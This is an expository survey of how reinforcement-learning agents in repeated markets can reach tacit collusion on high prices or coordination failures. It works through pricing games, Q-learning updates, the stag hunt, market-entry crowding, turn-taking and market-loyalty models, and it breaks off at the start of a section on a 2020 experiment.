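# Unintended cooperation and coordination failure among reinforcement learners in markets

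## Background: repeated markets and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The program tries actions, records the reward that follows, and over time shifts towards the actions that earn the most reward. Firms can use it to set prices, bid in auctions or trade. When several such programs work in the same market, each one alters the conditions under which the others learn, and together they can settle into a stable pattern that none of their owners chose. Economists have mostly studied one such pattern, in which prices stay well above the competitive level. Learning agents can also get stuck in the worse of two stable outcomes, too many of them can make the same choice, or they can keep trading with one partner for no good reason. Computer scientists study much the same dynamics to help artificial agents cooperate, because restraint that costs customers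 money when sellers practise it can be valuable among agents that share a resource.

*Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) gives the example of two firms, such as booksellers, that sell identical goods online. Competition is fierce and margins are thin. The manager of the first firm installs a program that experiments with pricing rules to find the most profitable one. She does not understand how it works and cannot predict which rule it will adopt. The manager of the second firm, who knows nothing of this, installs a similar program. Profits dip slightly at first. Later, prices and profits rise together, and both managers conclude that the software was a good purchase.

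Nobody intended that result. Both managers wanted profit and both developers wrote software to seek it, but none of them asked for coordination with the rival, no line of code sets a high price, and the firms exchanged no messages. The case therefore differs from a cartel that uses software to carry out an agreement, and from a program written to follow the rival's price increases. Economists call collusion without any agreement or communication "tacit collusion". Competition law mostly targets agreements, so the possibility of tacit collusion worries lawyers as well as economists.

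Some commercial pricing software already uses learning algorithms, though it is hard to say how much. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) cites a count of more than 130 companies that offered 185 pricing algorithms for online retail in 2021. Most of these may not be learning algorithms. In a survey cited by *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), 27% of the companies that sell repricing software report that their algorithms are self-learning.

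### One-period and repeated games

In economics, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In a one-period game, all players choose once and at the same time. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Players need not do well in a Nash equilibrium, and in many games they do badly.

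A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version given in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), two players who both cooperate get 3 each, two who both defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Defecting brings a player 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and both players end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

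In the stag hunt, by contrast, a player's best action depends on what the other does. Two hunters who go after a stag together get 4 each. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 1. Each hunter therefore does best by matching the other. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria, and both hunters prefer the first. If they both hunt hare, neither can do better by switching alone, and the result is a coordination failure. Which equilibrium two learning agents will reach is a separate question from the one most of the pricing literature studies.

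In a repeated game, players play the same one-period game over and over and can base each action on what happened earlier. They care about the whole stream of payoffs, which they discount by a factor δ between 0 and 1 that measures their patience. A payoff of π received t periods from now is worth δ^t π today, so receiving π in every period forever, starting today, is worth π/(1 − δ).

### A pricing game in numbers

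Two sellers offer similar but not identical products, and each unit costs 1 to supply. They set their prices p₁ and p₂ at the same moment. Buyers then choose between the two products and buying nothing, and the share of them who choose seller 1 is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ].

The 2 is the quality of the product. The 0.25 measures how different buyers consider the two products; the closer it is to zero, the more readily they switch to the cheaper one. The lone 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. Seller 1 earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) used these values in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* for the simulations that set off most of the present debate. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, still calls this kind of duopoly the workhorse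 environment of the literature.

Where should a seller put its price? A small increase earns more on every unit it still sells and drives some buyers away. With this demand function the two effects cancel when

p₁ − 1 = 0.25 / (1 − q₁).

Both sellers satisfy the condition when each charges about 1.473. Each then serves 47.1% of buyers, and the condition gives a margin of 0.25/0.529 ≈ 0.473, which matches this price. This is the Nash equilibrium of the one-period game, so 1.473 is the competitive price. It is well above cost because the products differ, so a seller who charges slightly more than its rival still keeps some of its customers.

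A single owner of both products would set a higher price, because some of the buyers who abandon product 1 switch to product 2, and the owner loses only those who leave the market. With equal prices, the condition becomes p − 1 = 0.25/(1 − 2q), where 1 − 2q is the share of people who buy nothing. This gives a monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, of about 1.925. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) rebuilt the game from scratch in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* and report the same two prices. Moving from the lower price to the higher one raises the share of people who buy nothing from 5.7% to 27.0%, and everyone who still buys pays more.

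Suppose each seller can choose only between these two prices. The exponential term is 8.23 for a price of 1.473 and 1.35 for a price of 1.925. A seller who undercuts the other therefore gets 8.23/(8.23 + 1.35 + 1) = 77.8% of buyers at a margin of 0.473, for a profit of 0.368. The other seller gets 12.8% of buyers at a margin of 0.925, for a profit of 0.118. The profits for each pair of prices are as follows, with seller A's first in each cell.

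| | B charges 1.473 | B charges 1.925 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 1.473** | 0.223, 0.223 | 0.368, 0.118 |
| **A charges 1.925** | 0.118, 0.368 | 0.337, 0.337 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperate" means "charge 1.925". If its rival charges 1.925, seller A earns 0.368 by undercutting and 0.337 by matching. If its rival charges 1.473, seller A earns 0.223 at the low price and 0.118 at the high one. The low price earns more in both cases, so two sellers who play once earn 0.223 each, about a third less than if both had charged 1.925. Buyers, who make no choices in the game, benefit from the lower price.

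Simulations rarely end at exactly the competitive price (1.473) or the monopoly price (1.925), so researchers report where an outcome lies between the two. The price index, (p − 1.473)/(1.925 − 1.473), is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. The profit index, (π − 0.223)/(0.337 − 0.223), does the same for profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso use the price index and Calvano and colleagues use the profit index, so figures from different papers may not be directly comparable. If both sellers charge 1.70, the price index is 0.50, but each earns 0.304 and the profit index is 0.71. Profit rises more slowly near the monopoly price, so sellers get most of the gain well before they reach it.

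### When a threat can hold the price up

Repetition changes the sellers' problem because a price cut today can have consequences later. Harrington gives the simplest strategy that exploits this, called a trigger strategy. A seller starts at the high price and keeps charging it as long as no seller has ever charged less. After any undercut, the seller charges the competitive price permanently.

Suppose both sellers follow it with 1.925 as the high price. A seller who goes along earns 0.3375 in every period (the 0.337 of the table, to one more digit), which is worth 0.3375/(1 − δ). A seller who cheats has a better option than dropping all the way to 1.473. Against a rival at 1.925 the most profitable price is about 1.66, and it brings 0.4117 in the period of the cut. From then on both charge the competitive price and the cheater earns 0.2230 per period. Going along is at least as good as cheating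 if

0.3375/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.4117 + δ × 0.2230/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives

δ ≥ (0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2230) ≈ 0.39.

Calvano and colleagues likewise put the threshold at about 0.4. The calculation must use the most profitable undercut. If it considered only an undercut to 1.473, the threshold would fall to about 0.21 and the high price would seem easier to sustain than it is. The patient sellers in their main simulations have δ = 0.95, well above the threshold, so keeping the high price is worth 6.75 to them and undercutting is worth 4.65.

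A threat also has to be credible, meaning that the seller who must carry it out would want to. This threat is credible because once the rival charges 1.473, the seller's best reply is to charge 1.473 too.

Patient sellers can deter price cuts with much less than permanent punishment. Suppose they return to 1.925 after a single period at the competitive price. The cheater gains 0.0742 at once and loses 0.1145 one period later, or 0.1088 after discounting at 0.95, so the cut is still unprofitable. This milder punishment works if δ is above roughly 0.65. It is relevant to learning agents because their response to a price cut, when they respond at all, appears to be more like a brief price war than a permanent one.

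Theory shows that patient sellers can sustain the monopoly price, but not that they will. Charging 1.473 in every period, regardless of what happened before, is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and if the sellers are patient enough, so are many outcomes in between. Which equilibrium two learning programs reach, if any, depends on how they learn.

### Q-learning

Most of the experiments use Q-learning, a method that Watkins proposed in 1989 for a single decision-maker in an unknown environment. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every state s and action a. In the pricing game, the state is usually the pair of prices from the previous period, and the action is the agent's next price. Each entry is an estimate of the profit from charging price a in state s, plus the discounted profit from choosing the best prices afterwards. With two possible prices, there are four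 states and eight entries. Calvano and colleagues allow 15 prices, which makes 225 states and 3,375 entries.

After each period the agent revises the entry it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [ π + δ × max Q(s′, a′) ].

Here π is the profit the agent has just earned and s′ is its new state. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the largest entry for that state, which is the agent's current estimate of what the future is worth from there. The bracket is therefore a new estimate of the action's value. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. All other entries stay the same.

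One step with invented estimates shows the arithmetic. Let α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, and suppose both sellers charged 1.925 last period. In that state the agent's table holds 6.00 for charging 1.925 again and 6.10 for dropping to 1.473. It drops, and earns 0.368. The new state is "I charged 1.473, the rival charged 1.925", and the largest entry there is 5.50, perhaps because the rival has tended to answer cuts with cuts. The fresh estimate is 0.368 + 0.95 × 5.50 = 5.593, and the entry becomes

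0.85 × 6.10 + 0.15 × 5.593 = 6.024.

The estimate has fallen, even though the cut earned more that period than holding the price would have. A second identical experience would lower it to 5.959, which is below 6.00, and from then on the agent would prefer a price of 1.925 in this state.

Even the eight-entry table can represent a trigger strategy. The table must assign a higher value to charging 1.925 than to charging 1.473 when both sellers charged 1.925 last period, and a higher value to charging 1.473 in the other three states. After a single price cut, two agents with such tables would charge 1.473 forever. Nobody programs these values in, and the dispute is over whether agents learn anything like them.

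### Exploration

An agent that always took the action with the highest entry might never discover that another one is better, so it has to explore by sometimes trying other actions. In the most common scheme, called ε-greedy, the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest entry. Calvano and colleagues let ε shrink over time as e^(−βt), where t is the number of periods elapsed. With β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, a value they focus on, the agent still acts at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and 1.8% of the time after a million.

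Agents can also explore using the Boltzmann scheme, in which the probability of an action rises smoothly with its Q-value, so the agent tries prices it estimates to be nearly optimal more often than those it estimates to be bad. Another method, optimistic initialisation, needs no randomness. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithmic collusion* that the programmer initially fills the table with values higher than anything the agent can earn. Each action the agent tries then earns less than its estimate, so the agent lowers that estimate and moves on to another action, until the estimates become realistic. The choice of exploration method can affect the prices the agents end up charging.

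Q-learning updates only one entry of its Q-table at a time, so it needs a long period of exploration, which costs the firm money throughout. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* calls learning at this pace impractical in a live market. A firm using Q-learning would probably train the agent in a simulation before deploying it.

### When the others are learning too

A single Q-learning agent provably converges to an optimal policy under fairly general conditions, provided that the environment follows fixed rules and the agent keeps trying every action while gradually favoring those it estimates to be best. Researchers who put several Q-learners into one market usually use the algorithm unchanged. Each agent learns from its own rewards and treats the others as part of the environment, which computer scientists call independent learning.

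The theorem no longer applies, because what an agent earns in a given state now depends on what its rival does there, and the rival's behavior is changing. Early in the two-price game, the rival still chooses at random, with each price equally likely. A price of 1.925 then earns an average of (0.337 + 0.118)/2, or about 0.228, and a price of 1.473 earns about 0.295. Later, the rival may have settled on 1.925 after some histories and on 1.473 after others, so these averages are out of date. Entries that the agent has not used since will still reflect them. Exploration makes this worse, because one agent's random prices add noise to the other's data.

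According to Garrido-Merchán, an independent learner's picture of its situation is correct exactly when the other agents hold their behaviour fixed, and it fails when they learn. In general, then, nothing guarantees that a group of Q-learners will converge, or that each will be playing a best reply to the others if they do. Both may still happen, so researchers have to run the agents and check afterwards. They usually do this by switching off learning and exploration, which fixes each agent's policy. An agent facing a fixed rival has an ordinary one-player problem, so researchers can calculate exactly how much it could gain by behaving differently.

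### Two meanings of "collusion"

Researchers use the word "collusion" in two senses, and several of their disagreements stem from this difference. In the wide sense, it covers any lasting high price that learning algorithms reach without human design. Bichler and colleagues adopt this definition, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) likewise applies the term to learned prices above the one-period Nash equilibrium. The practical argument for this definition is that a high price affects customers in the same way whatever strategy produces it.

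The narrow sense comes from the economics of cartels. For Harrington, firms collude when their strategies reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for deviating. He points out that a government price floor also produces high prices, and nobody would call that collusion. In their 2020 paper, Calvano and colleagues add that a firm would soon discard a program that grossly failed to maximise profit, so high prices that rest on such a failure should concern competition authorities less. That argument assumes that firms would notice the failure, but the managers in Harrington's story might not, because they are pleased with their rising profits. In 2023 they called high prices sustained by reward and punishment "genuine" collusion, and high prices that result from a failure to maximise profit "spurious" collusion.

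The narrow definition also requires more than a visible reaction. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso insist that a punishment scheme must respond to departures from a particular path and make them unprofitable. If a rival lowers its price after another firm does, that meets the first condition at most.

From here on, "high prices" means prices above the competitive price, whatever the cause. "Enforced collusion" means high prices that last because rivals respond to a price cut in a way that makes it unprofitable. An agent with no memory of past prices cannot punish a price cut, and an agent with a discount factor of zero is not deterred by punishment because it gives no weight to future profits. Two such agents may still reach high prices, but not through enforced collusion.

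## Coordination failures: worse equilibria, crowding and market loyalty

Sellers who end up with high prices profit from them, but agents that learn side by side can also reach outcomes that are bad for themselves. An outcome is a coordination failure if every agent would be better off in another available equilibrium, or if the agents' actions do not fit together. For example, two hunters may both chase hares when a stag would have fed them better, or ten firms may enter a market with room for four. In other cases the agents split into groups that behave differently, and the split helps them. None of the cases below involves threats or punishment.

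### How learning agents reach the worse equilibrium

In the stag hunt described earlier, hunting the stag yields a reward of 4 with a partner and 1 alone, and hunting hare always yields 3. Suppose two Q-learners play this game, each with one estimate per action. At first both choose at random, so hunting the stag yields only 2.5 on average. Both agents learn that hare is better, which is correct as long as the partner acts at random.

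As exploration fades, each agent hunts hare more often, so the other is less likely to have a partner when it hunts stag. If both prefer hare and still explore 10% of the time, each hunts stag in 5% of rounds, and hunting stag pays 1.15 on average. This strengthens the evidence against hunting stag, even though the payoffs haven't changed and a joint stag hunt still pays 4.

A lucky streak could rescue the agents, but it would have to be long, and both agents would need one at about the same time. With a learning rate of 0.15 and a stag estimate of 2.5, an agent needs three joint hunts in a row to lift the estimate above 3 (to 2.73, 2.92 and then 3.08). Hunting stag alone once then lowers it to 2.77.

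Hunting the stag is worthwhile only if the partner also hunts it with at least some critical probability p*. Here the expected payoff from hunting the stag, 4p + 1(1 − p), must reach the alternative's payoff of 3, so p* = 2/3. This limits how much the learners can explore and still sustain the good equilibrium. A partner that prefers the stag but explores with probability ε hunts it with probability 1 − ε/2, which is below 2/3 whenever ε is above 2/3. With the exploration schedule of Calvano and colleagues' pricing simulations, ε stays above 2/3 for roughly the first 100,000 periods. During those periods, hunting the stag has the lower expected payoff even if the partner already prefers it.

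Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, describe how the outcome generally depends on the agents' initial beliefs. Two agents end up hunting the stag together if each starts out believing that the other will hunt it with a probability above a threshold p*, and they end up with the safe action if both start below p*. If one starts above and the other below, the result depends on the details of the learning rule.

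Economists call the stag equilibrium payoff-dominant, because it pays both players more, and the hare equilibrium risk-dominant. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against a partner who is equally likely to choose either. Hare is risk-dominant here because p* is above 1/2. Comparing the losses from being the only player to switch gives the same result, since the loss is 1 from the stag equilibrium (4 − 3) and 2 from the hare equilibrium (3 − 1). Which equilibrium is risk-dominant depends heavily on the payoff for hunting the stag alone, even though neither player receives it in either equilibrium. If it rose from 1 to 2.5, p* would drop to 1/3 and the stag would be risk-dominant.

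### Which equilibrium survives rare mistakes

Agents that keep making occasional mistakes move between equilibria. Garrido-Merchán calculates exactly how much time they spend at each one in the stag hunt under a rule called log-linear learning. At each step, one of the two agents is selected at random to reconsider its action while the other keeps its own. The selected agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the action's payoff against the partner's current action. At β = 0, both actions are equally likely. The larger β is, the more reliably the agent picks the better action.

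The calculation uses a potential, a function Φ of the two agents' actions. When one agent switches action, Φ changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. In the stag hunt, Φ is 0 if both hunt hare, −1 if both hunt the stag and −2 if they differ. A hunter who abandons a joint stag hunt lowers their payoff from 4 to 3 and Φ from −1 to −2. A lone stag hunter who switches to hare raises their payoff from 1 to 3 and Φ from −2 to 0.

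Now take two situations x and y that differ only in one agent's action. When chance selects that agent, it moves from x to y with probability

e^(βu(y)) / [ e^(βu(x)) + e^(βu(y)) ],

and from y to x with the same expression, except that e^(βu(x)) is on top. The long-run shares of time are unique, so it is enough to find shares at which moves from x to y and moves from y to x balance. That requires

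share(y) / share(x) = e^(β[u(y) − u(x)]) = e^(β[Φ(y) − Φ(x)]),

so each situation's share of time is proportional to e^(βΦ). *Path to Stochastic Stability* (2018) gives the same result for every game that has a potential. In the stag hunt the weights are 1 for hare, e^(−β) for stag and e^(−2β) for each of the two mismatches, which leads to these shares:

| β | Both hunt stag | Both hunt hare | Mismatch |
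|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.259 | 0.427 | 0.314 |
| 2 | 0.115 | 0.853 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | almost 0 |

At β = 10, the agents spend 99.995% of their time at the equilibrium worth 3. As β grows and they make fewer mistakes, they spend less time at the equilibrium worth 4.

The reason is how long each equilibrium lasts. At β = 10, an agent that reconsiders while both hunt stag switches to hare about once in 22,000 times, because switching lowers its payoff by 1. An agent that reconsiders while both hunt hare switches to stag about once in 485 million times, because switching lowers its payoff by 2. After either switch, the next agent to reconsider is equally likely to be the one that switched, which switches back, or its partner, which follows. Joint hare hunting therefore lasts about 22,000 times as long as joint stag hunting.

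Garrido-Merchán concludes that independent learners who keep exploring select the equilibrium that best withstands the partner's mistakes, and that more data, a larger network or a better learning rate will not change this. The calculation supports this conclusion for log-linear learning in the very long run. But training runs are finite, and at β = 20, two agents that start out hunting the stag would typically keep doing so for about a billion steps. In practice, the starting point would therefore determine which equilibrium is observed. Q-learners whose exploration falls to zero can also get stuck at either equilibrium.

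Other learning rules also favor risk-dominant conventions. In a model by the economist Peyton Young, agents respond to a random sample of their opponents' recent actions and occasionally err. *An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions with Applications to Multiagent Learning* (2012) cites his result that only the risk-dominant convention survives as errors become rare, if memories and samples are large enough and a sample covers at most half of the remembered history. But *Stochastic stability in spatial games* points out that with more than two actions, an action can be risk-dominant in every pairwise comparison and still not survive.

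The safer equilibrium is sometimes also the better one. Garrido-Merchán also considers a game that pays both players 3 if they match on one action, 1 if they match on the other and 0 if they fail to match. The critical probability for the better action is only 1/4, so it is worth choosing even with a partner who picks at random. *A risk-security tradeoff in graphical coordination games* (2019) finds that log-linear learning selects the outcome with the highest total payoff in a class of coordination games on networks, whatever the shape of the network. The stag hunt is harder because a player who hunts stag alone gives up a large payoff.

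Programmers can counter this coordination failure by biasing the agents towards the risky action. Garrido-Merchán lists optimistic initialisation, leniency and hysteresis as ways to do this. A lenient agent disregards many of the low rewards it gets early in training, when its partner is still exploring. An agent with hysteresis lowers its estimates more slowly than it raises them.

### Rewarding an agent for its partner's payoff

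Peysakhovich and Lerer changed the reward instead. Their "prosocial" agent receives (1 − w) times its own payoff plus w times its partner's. With w = 1/2, the agent still gets 4 when both hunt stag and 3 when both hunt hare. If one hunts stag and the other hare, the agent gets (1 + 3)/2 = 2, whichever it hunts. Against a random partner, hunting stag now yields 3 on average and hunting hare 2.5, and p* falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

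One such agent may be enough. It starts hunting the stag early and does so more and more often, until its selfish partner does better by joining. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that raising w for either agent enlarges the set of starting beliefs that lead to joint hunting, and that joint hunting becomes the only stable outcome if w is high enough for either one. In the numerical example, this takes w = 1, since an agent with w = 1/2 that is sure its partner will hunt hare still gets 3 from hare and only 2 from the stag.

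They tested the idea with policy gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that brought more reward. In a two-player game that paid 2 for a joint hunt and 1 for the safe action, they varied the payoff for hunting alone. Selfish pairs often failed to coordinate on the joint hunt. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, though neither guaranteed success.

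Larger groups gave mixed results. When five agents sat on a star-shaped network, making only the central one prosocial greatly raised the chance of a good outcome, but when all five were linked to one another, making one agent prosocial had little effect. In a third game, five agents each chose an effort from 0 to 5, and each agent's reward was a multiple of the lowest effort in the group, minus a deduction for its own effort. They coordinated poorly even when all of them were prosocial and the multiple was high.

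In more complex games, the effect depended on what the agents were likely to find by chance while exploring. In one game, two agents on a 5 × 5 grid could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matured, when picking it gave both agents 2. Random movement often led an agent to a mature plant, so when one agent waited, the other easily learned to wait too. In another game, a stag moved towards the nearest agent, which usually ran into it alone and lost points. Even a prosocial agent therefore learned to keep away, and making only one of the two agents prosocial helped little.

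Peysakhovich and Lerer mention further limits. The partner must be able to adapt, a prosocial agent is open to exploitation in a social dilemma, and other agents' payoffs add noise to the reward when the agent has little influence on them.

Agents can also learn to coordinate well with the partners they trained with but poorly with others. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, trained groups of ten agents to navigate a small road grid. Some groups learned to drive on one side of the road and some on the other. Agents did well within their own group and worse when mixed with agents from a group with the opposite convention. To address this, Lerer and Peysakhovich gave the learner a few examples of how the group it would join behaved, and rewarded it during training for imitating them as well as for reaching its goal.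 This also worked in the grid game with the stag, where agents rarely learned to hunt together by themselves.

### Crowding

In the stag hunt an action becomes more attractive when others choose it, but in a crowded market it becomes less attractive, so agents there do badly if they all learn the same thing.

Suppose ten firms decide in each period whether to enter a market. With m entrants, each entrant earns 4.5 − m, and a firm that stays out earns 0. Four entrants earn 0.5 each, and a fifth would lower each entrant's profit to −0.5, so any arrangement in which exactly four firms enter is an equilibrium. Suppose two firms entered last period and earned 2.5 each, and all ten firms learn of this. If all ten enter, each loses 5.5. If they all then conclude that entry is unprofitable, the market is empty, even though a single entrant would have earned 3.5. The firms overshoot because they all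 react to the same news at the same time; if they reconsidered one at a time, they would stop at four entrants.

Economists have studied such market-entry games since the 1980s. Brian Arthur's El Farol problem of 1994 concerns a bar that is pleasant only when it is not too full. Any forecast of attendance that everybody shares turns out wrong, because everybody goes when it predicts an empty bar and stays home when it predicts a full one. Challet and Zhang simplified the problem in the minority game of 1997, in which players repeatedly choose one of two sides and those on the less popular side win.

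The number of entrants can be close to ideal while the individuals do poorly. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the number of people entering a market settled near its capacity, although individual choices remained hard to predict. The example of the ten firms shows why that is weak evidence of success. If each firm enters at random with a probability of 0.39, about 3.9 firms enter on average, which is close to the ideal four. But entry then pays zero on average, because the bad periods cancel out the good ones, whereas four fixed entrants would have earned 2 between them in every period.

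Reinforcement learners sometimes solve a coordination problem by becoming different from one another. *Spontaneous Segregation of Agents Across Double Auction Markets* (Alorić, Sollich and McBurney, 2015) describes a model of drivers looking for parking along a one-way street. Spaces closer to the centre bring higher rewards, but drivers who reach the centre without parking are penalised. The drivers start out identical and differ only in their early luck, yet they split into a group that always looks near the centre and a group that settles for spaces further out. This split is useful, although some drivers benefit more than others.

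### Taking turns

Agents could share a scarce prize more evenly by taking turns. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether Q-learners learn to do this in what they call the Honey-Jar Game. In each episode, n agents start two steps from a jar and repeatedly choose to move or stay. An agent that arrives first and alone gets 100. If several but not all arrive together, each gets 100/n (or 100/n² in a second version), and if all arrive together, nobody gets anything. The ideal is perfect alternation, in which every agent wins once in any n consecutive episodes.

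The usual measures cannot detect when agents fail to take turns. One common fairness measure divides the smallest number of wins by the largest, counting only agents that have won at least once. If one agent wins every time, fairness is a perfect 1 and total reward is at its maximum, just as it would be if the agents took turns. Two agents that move at random also score well. They tie in only 5 of 27 episodes, reach 0.97 on fairness and collect 82% of the available reward.

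Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore look at which agents reach the jar in each episode. With n agents, their main measure takes every run of n consecutive episodes, divides the number of different agents that reached the jar by the total number of arrivals, squares the result and reduces it for ties. With three agents, the winners A, B, C give a score of 1 and A, A, A gives 1/9. If B wins, then C wins, then A and B tie, there are three different agents and four arrivals, so the score is (3/4)² × 5/6 = 0.47. If x of the n agents alternate perfectly and the others never win, the score is (x/n)², so any score can be converted into an equivalent number of perfectly alternating agents. The figures below are for Q-learners that can see who won the previous episode.

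| Agents | Score, random play | Score, Q-learners | Equivalent agents, random play | Equivalent agents, Q-learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.486 | 0.322 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 0.359 | 0.142 | 1.80 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 0.243 | 0.062 | 2.46 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 0.147 | 0.047 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.048 | 3.33 | 2.19 |

The Q-learners did worse than chance for every group size. The same was true on the other measures that Papadopoulos and colleagues devised, with one small exception among ten agents. Their scores rose early in training, then fell below the level of random play as exploration faded. No group of Q-learners was reported to collect more than 68% of the available reward. A deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network, did no better in a test with three agents.

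Several things make turn-taking difficult. An agent that holds back today gets its reward only when its turn comes, up to n − 1 episodes later, and only if the others hold back too. All the agents stop exploring at the same time, so they can get stuck in a pattern that none of them can improve alone. They also cannot signal whose turn it is, whereas some pairs of people in a related two-player game alternated almost perfectly when they could watch each other move.

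One weakness of the experiment is that the pairs trained for only 1,000 episodes, which is very few for Q-learning, although the groups of ten trained for 385,281 and still failed. Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested agents that see only the current positions, and they seem mistaken in maintaining that such agents could represent a rota. Every episode starts from the same positions, so once these agents stop learning and exploring, they repeat the same episode with the same winner or the same tie. Their failure was almost inevitable, so the agents in the table provide the fairer test.

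Whether turn-taking is desirable depends on who the agents are. It lets machines share a radio channel fairly and without waste, but taking turns to win auctions is a well-known way for bidders to run a cartel.

### Loyalty to a market

A buyer wants to be where the sellers are, but would rather not compete with other buyers there. Alorić, Sollich and colleagues (2015), in *Emergence of Cooperative Long-term Market Loyalty in Double Auction Markets*, built a model to find out whether identical traders would form lasting attachments to particular markets. Researchers had seen such loyalty among complicated programs in trading tournaments, and the model uses very simple ones.

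In each period, 200 traders each choose whether to buy or sell, and whether to do so at market 1 or market 2. Both markets are double auctions, in which buyers submit bids and sellers submit asks. Bids and asks are random, with averages of 10.5 and 9.5 respectively and a standard deviation of 1. Each market sets a single price, about 9.8 at market 1, which favours buyers, and about 10.2 at market 2, which favours sellers. Buyers who bid less than the price and sellers who ask more do not trade. The market pairs the rest at random, and anyone left without a partner earns nothing. A buyer who trades earns the bid minus the price, and a seller earns the price minus the ask.

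The traders learn only from their own earnings. Each keeps a score A, called an attraction, for each of the four actions. After a period in which the chosen action earned S, the trader updates the scores as follows:

- chosen action: new A = (1 − r) × old A + r × S
- other actions: new A = (1 − r) × old A

Memory lasts about 1/r periods, where r is the forgetting rate. The trader then picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(βA), where A is the action's score and β is the intensity of choice. Unlike in Q-learning, the scores of unused actions fade towards zero.

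A rough calculation shows how β can produce loyalty. At these prices, all four actions earn about 0.57 on average if there are about 1.2 buyers per seller at market 1 and about 1.2 sellers per buyer at market 2. Suppose a lucky trader has an attraction of 0.5 to buying at market 1 and none to the other three actions. With β = 7.14, the trader repeats this action 92% of the time, so the attraction moves towards 0.92 × 0.57 = 0.52 and the habit sustains itself. With β = 3.45, the trader repeats it only 65% of the time, so the attraction falls towards 0.37. This makes the action even less likely, and eventually all four attractions are equal again.

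Simulations by Alorić and colleagues at these two values of β showed the same contrast. The traders remained one homogeneous group at 3.45 but split into four groups, one for each action, at 7.14. Estimates of the threshold for this version of the model range from about 5 to 8, depending on the method. The split occurs most readily when both markets set a neutral price, so it does not depend on the markets being different.

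Two of the groups buy at the buyers' market or sell at the sellers' market. These traders earn more per trade but often fail to find a partner. The other two groups accept the less favourable price. More of their orders drop out, but those that remain are in the minority at that market and always find a partner. If every trader insisted on the better price, the buyers' market would have only buyers, the sellers' market would have only sellers, and nobody would trade.

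Traders who accept the worse price earn less while they do so, but they eventually change groups, so over a very long time everyone earns the same on average. Alorić and colleagues compared returns in a simplified version of the model, in which each trader has a fixed tendency to buy or sell and learns only where to trade. The divided population earned more on average than an undivided one with the same β, and more than it would in the equilibrium where all four actions earn the same return, though the differences were fairly small. Loyalty here is therefore a useful division of labour, but traders with long memories may wait a very long time for their losses to even out, because the time traders spend in a group seems to grow exponentially with the length of their memory.

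The arrangement is also not a Nash equilibrium, because a trader who knew the true payoff of each action would switch. The loyal traders stay only because they have no recent experience of the alternatives. In this respect, their cooperation resembles the "spurious" collusion of sellers who set high prices because they fail to maximise profit.

Memory also affects which pattern emerges. In the simplified model, traders who remember fewer than about 18 periods always split between the markets once β is high enough. With longer memories, the same population can also end up almost entirely at one market or the other. *Market fragmentation and market consolidation* (2019) confirms that several steady states coexist when memory is long, and adds that a population can stay in a temporary one for a long time before it reaches its final state. *Fragmentation in trader preferences among multiple markets*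 (2020) finds that with three markets, a population with long memories and a high β rarely ends up with loyal groups at all three.

Loyalty carries risks that the average returns do not reflect. Traders who use only one market are more exposed if it crashes, and dividing traders among markets can reduce trade in each one.

Alorić and colleagues also ran a preliminary test in a more realistic setting, with 2,000 traders, limited budgets, a continuous order book and some knowledge of future dividends. The traders again split between the two markets. But the more slowly traders forget the actions they are not using, the higher β must be before they split. Alorić and colleagues leave open what happens when traders never forget these actions, just as a Q-learner does not forget the entries it is not using.

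## How Q-learning agents come to charge high prices

A seller that remembers its rival's last price can respond to it, unlike the traders in the loyalty model. It is hard to tell from prices alone whether learning agents do this. In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak let Q-learners decide how much to produce. The agents produced less than in the Nash equilibrium, which raised the market price. But agents with no memory and no regard for the future produced even less, though they could not have been deterring one another. In their 2020 experiment, Calvano and colleagues therefore examined the agents' strategies as well as their prices.

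### The 2020 experiment

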